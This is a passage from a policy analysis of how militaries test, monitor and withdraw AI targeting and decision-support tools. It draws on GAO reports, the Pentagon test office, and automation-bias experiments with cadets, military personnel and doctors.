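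Testers placed with units can collect the data themselves. Nobody compared the equipment that ATEC's wartime team assessed with the equipment it missed, so the evidence that the team improved safety is weak. But the interviews and surveys that later replaced the team were plainly a worse source of data.

In Ukraine, company engineers work near the front and quickly fix the problems users report. But their employers sell the systems, so the engineers have little reason to count strikes on the wrong target.

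### Testers who do not answer to the program

Strong evidence shows that independent testers find faults that users miss. The Pentagon's test office and ATEC both found that hackers could break into the Army's intelligence software, a weakness soldiers would have struggled to notice. The evidence that anyone acts on such findings is more mixed. When the test office later refused to approve a test plan for Palantir's data store, the Army went ahead with a less formal test.

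Besides formal independence, testers need time, access to data, and the right to keep an unwelcome finding on record. QinetiQ was separate from the Nimrod project team but signed off the safety case without reading the reports. ATEC withdrew its report on Palantir after the directorate that oversaw the competing system complained.

The Pentagon's test office now has less time and worse access to data. In June 2026, GAO reported that its remaining staff had taken on programs outside their expertise and had trouble getting test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, according to Military Times, but its coverage is thinnest there. Its staff worry that the services could choose the middle tier to avoid certain tests. GAO asked whether the office needs an explicit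 requirement to oversee these programs.

### Checks that fit the risk

The hard part of matching checks to risk is deciding who judges the risk and which factors they consider. The Army's pilot suggests that this approach saves time, but the Army has published no safety results, so there is no good evidence yet that it catches serious faults.

A dangerous tool can also fall outside the categories that trigger a review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive therefore covers a drone that selects its own target but not a program that suggests 1,000 targets to a tired officer. It would be better to base checks on how many people an error could kill and how likely the user is to notice the error.

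### Approved tools and waiver boards

People will use an approved tool if it is about as good as the alternatives. GenAI.mil has attracted well over a million users, so it probably replaced some use of public chatbots, although nobody measured that use before or after the launch. When units in Afghanistan asked for Palantir, Army headquarters gave them more of the system they were complaining about, and the units kept asking for Palantir.

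The evidence for waiver boards is the weakest, because there is no public list of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, and the Pentagon used the 2004 waiver power for urgent purchases too rarely to provide much evidence. A board would be safer if it had to give a written reason and an end date for each waiver, and if its head were not also responsible for rapid adoption.

### What AI changes

Suppliers replace AI models every few months, and a new version can correct one error while introducing another. A test of a model therefore doesn't stay useful for years, as a test of an unchanged truck does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that even a single version is hard to test fully.

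Many units may also depend on the same model. Suppose 100 units each use a different tool, and each tool has a 1% chance of failing badly this year. On average, one unit's tool will fail, and neighboring units can help. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all of them fail at once.

A shared model also makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose 100 units each use the same model 100 times a month, and a fault appears once in every 1,000 uses. One unit would encounter the fault about once every ten months and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the units would encounter it about ten times a month, so an office that collected their reports could see a pattern within weeks.

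That office would learn little about errors that users never see. Civilians killed because of a bad target list cannot report the error to the staff who used it. A neighboring unit that should have received a warning may not know the warning existed.

Some harm may occur without any error. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) argues that targeting software weakens restraint by producing so many lawful targets. An army whose analysts find 100 targets a year cannot strike more than that, but software might find 50 a day. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official who said that computer vision raised Maven's pace from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

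If Shereshevsky is right, a test that counts only wrong targets will miss much of the harm. One of his proposals is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He presents the argument as theory, and it is unclear whether armies without the software would destroy much less.

### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Experiments on automation bias have had mixed results, and two with military participants are fairly reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly correct or incorrect, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries,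 aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

In the easier rounds, when the AI's answer was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. These figures adjust for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the advice, leaving them nothing to change. The count covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

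The most important finding for safety review is that cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when told its testing was unfinished (4.6%). The civilians responded almost the same way in both cases. Trusting a tested tool more is reasonable, but it makes outdated tests dangerous, because people may trust a new version based on tests of the old one.

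The experiment may also underestimate the problem in real use. The advice was wrong about half the time, which would make most people wary. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate, so users may check models less as the models improve.

The other military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a close copy of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants trusted the AI less than human analysts, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detail about the information behind a recommendation reduced this distrust. Shereshevsky, who helped run the study, says it found no automation bias but warns against relying too heavily on one experiment.

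People may be more careful when they know researchers are watching, as a commenter at Schneier on Security suggests. Some reports from Gaza described officers approving the Lavender system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approvals were probably wrong. Someone who is reluctant to approve a strike may also still fail to notice that the target is a school.

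Doctors did worse with flawed advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors, who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, while the rest could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The advice was optional, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

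The doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

A chatbot's fluent, confident language may make this worse, but none of the studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* covers tested that directly. The problem can also occur without fluent language. The same medical review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The suggestions were only categories, and the first ten were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly, compared with 82% when the suggestions were right. Inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, compared with 80%.

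These results may differ partly because some advice was easier to check. A cadet in the easier rounds could compare the wings with a guide. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify, and explanations do not reliably help. An explanation based on the same outdated record could even make a wrong target more convincing. At Minab, a recent satellite image beside the record would probably have been more useful than an explanation.

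### Testing each new version

In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated short cycles, and ask users for their views throughout. It also wanted testers to use digital twins, virtual copies of a system that let them try many more conditions than a test range allows. Pentagon policy already included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but much less of them for major programs and the middle tier. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for formal agreements on continuing user input.

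GAO was writing about weapons in general. For an AI model, testers could rerun the same set of cases on every version, but the set has to be large. Suppose the old version makes mistakes in 1% of cases and the new one in 2%. In 500 cases, the old version would make about five mistakes and the new one about ten, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In 5,000 cases, they would make about 50 and 100, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. Testers should keep the cases secret so that the supplier cannot tune the model to them, and add new ones after each accident.

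User feedback helps less with targeting software. GAO's recommendations draw on the practices of leading companies, whose dissatisfied customers can complain or buy elsewhere. People near a target can do neither, so someone else would have to check whether they were harmed, for example by comparing a random sample of strikes with later images and local reports. The Pentagon has been cutting the staff who could do this.

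### Reporting faults and withdrawing a model

An incident report is much more useful if it includes the model version. Kreps proposes attaching the version to every recommendation, so that reports would include it automatically and soldiers would avoid the paperwork that made earlier reporting rules fail. Kreps also suggests giving several units the same data during an exercise and comparing their responses. If one unit strikes at once and another asks for more intelligence, commanders can find out why before a real operation.

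Someone must also be able to withdraw a faulty model from every unit quickly. White House policy prevents a supplier from disabling a model that the military depends on, so the government must hold this power. The Pentagon's test director can warn the secretary but cannot order a withdrawal. The Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude from national security systems, but the reason was a dispute over contract terms, not a fault found in testing.

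Withdrawing a system can also cause harm. Maven replaced several older systems, so staff who suddenly lost it in a war might have little to fall back on. Keeping the previous tested version ready would reduce this danger, because staff could use it for a few days with some loss of quality.

### The cost in time

Each of these measures adds delay, which can lead to deaths in a war, but some add much less than others. A computer can run 5,000 test cases overnight, automatic records take almost none of an operator's time, and a withdrawal causes delay only after someone finds a fault. An independent test of a new targeting tool, however, may take weeks or months.

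GAO argues that bringing in testers late causes much of the trouble. Air Force testers told GAO that they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiations to get data and models from a contractor, partly because they had joined the program too late to have the contract require them. Engineers also used to receive test findings only after officials had signed the final report, so they learned of faults later than they could have.

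The Pentagon and the Navy complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programs discovered late. The Pentagon also asked how much the recommendations would cost and save, but GAO left the Pentagon to weigh the costs. This is a gap in GAO's case, because the evidence that early, repeated testing saves time comes mainly from commercial companies.

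Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the military to adopt AI faster, but he wants to modernize testing rather than eliminate it. He argues that trust will determine how widely soldiers use AI, and that careless cuts to testing could discourage them from using it. The cadets were more willing to follow a tested adviser, which gives his argument some support. He also wants more investment in test environments and in red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

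Some needs, such as aircrews' need for threat warnings in the Iran war, are too urgent to wait for a tool to be tested. In those cases, an outside team can examine the tool's records from the first day of use.
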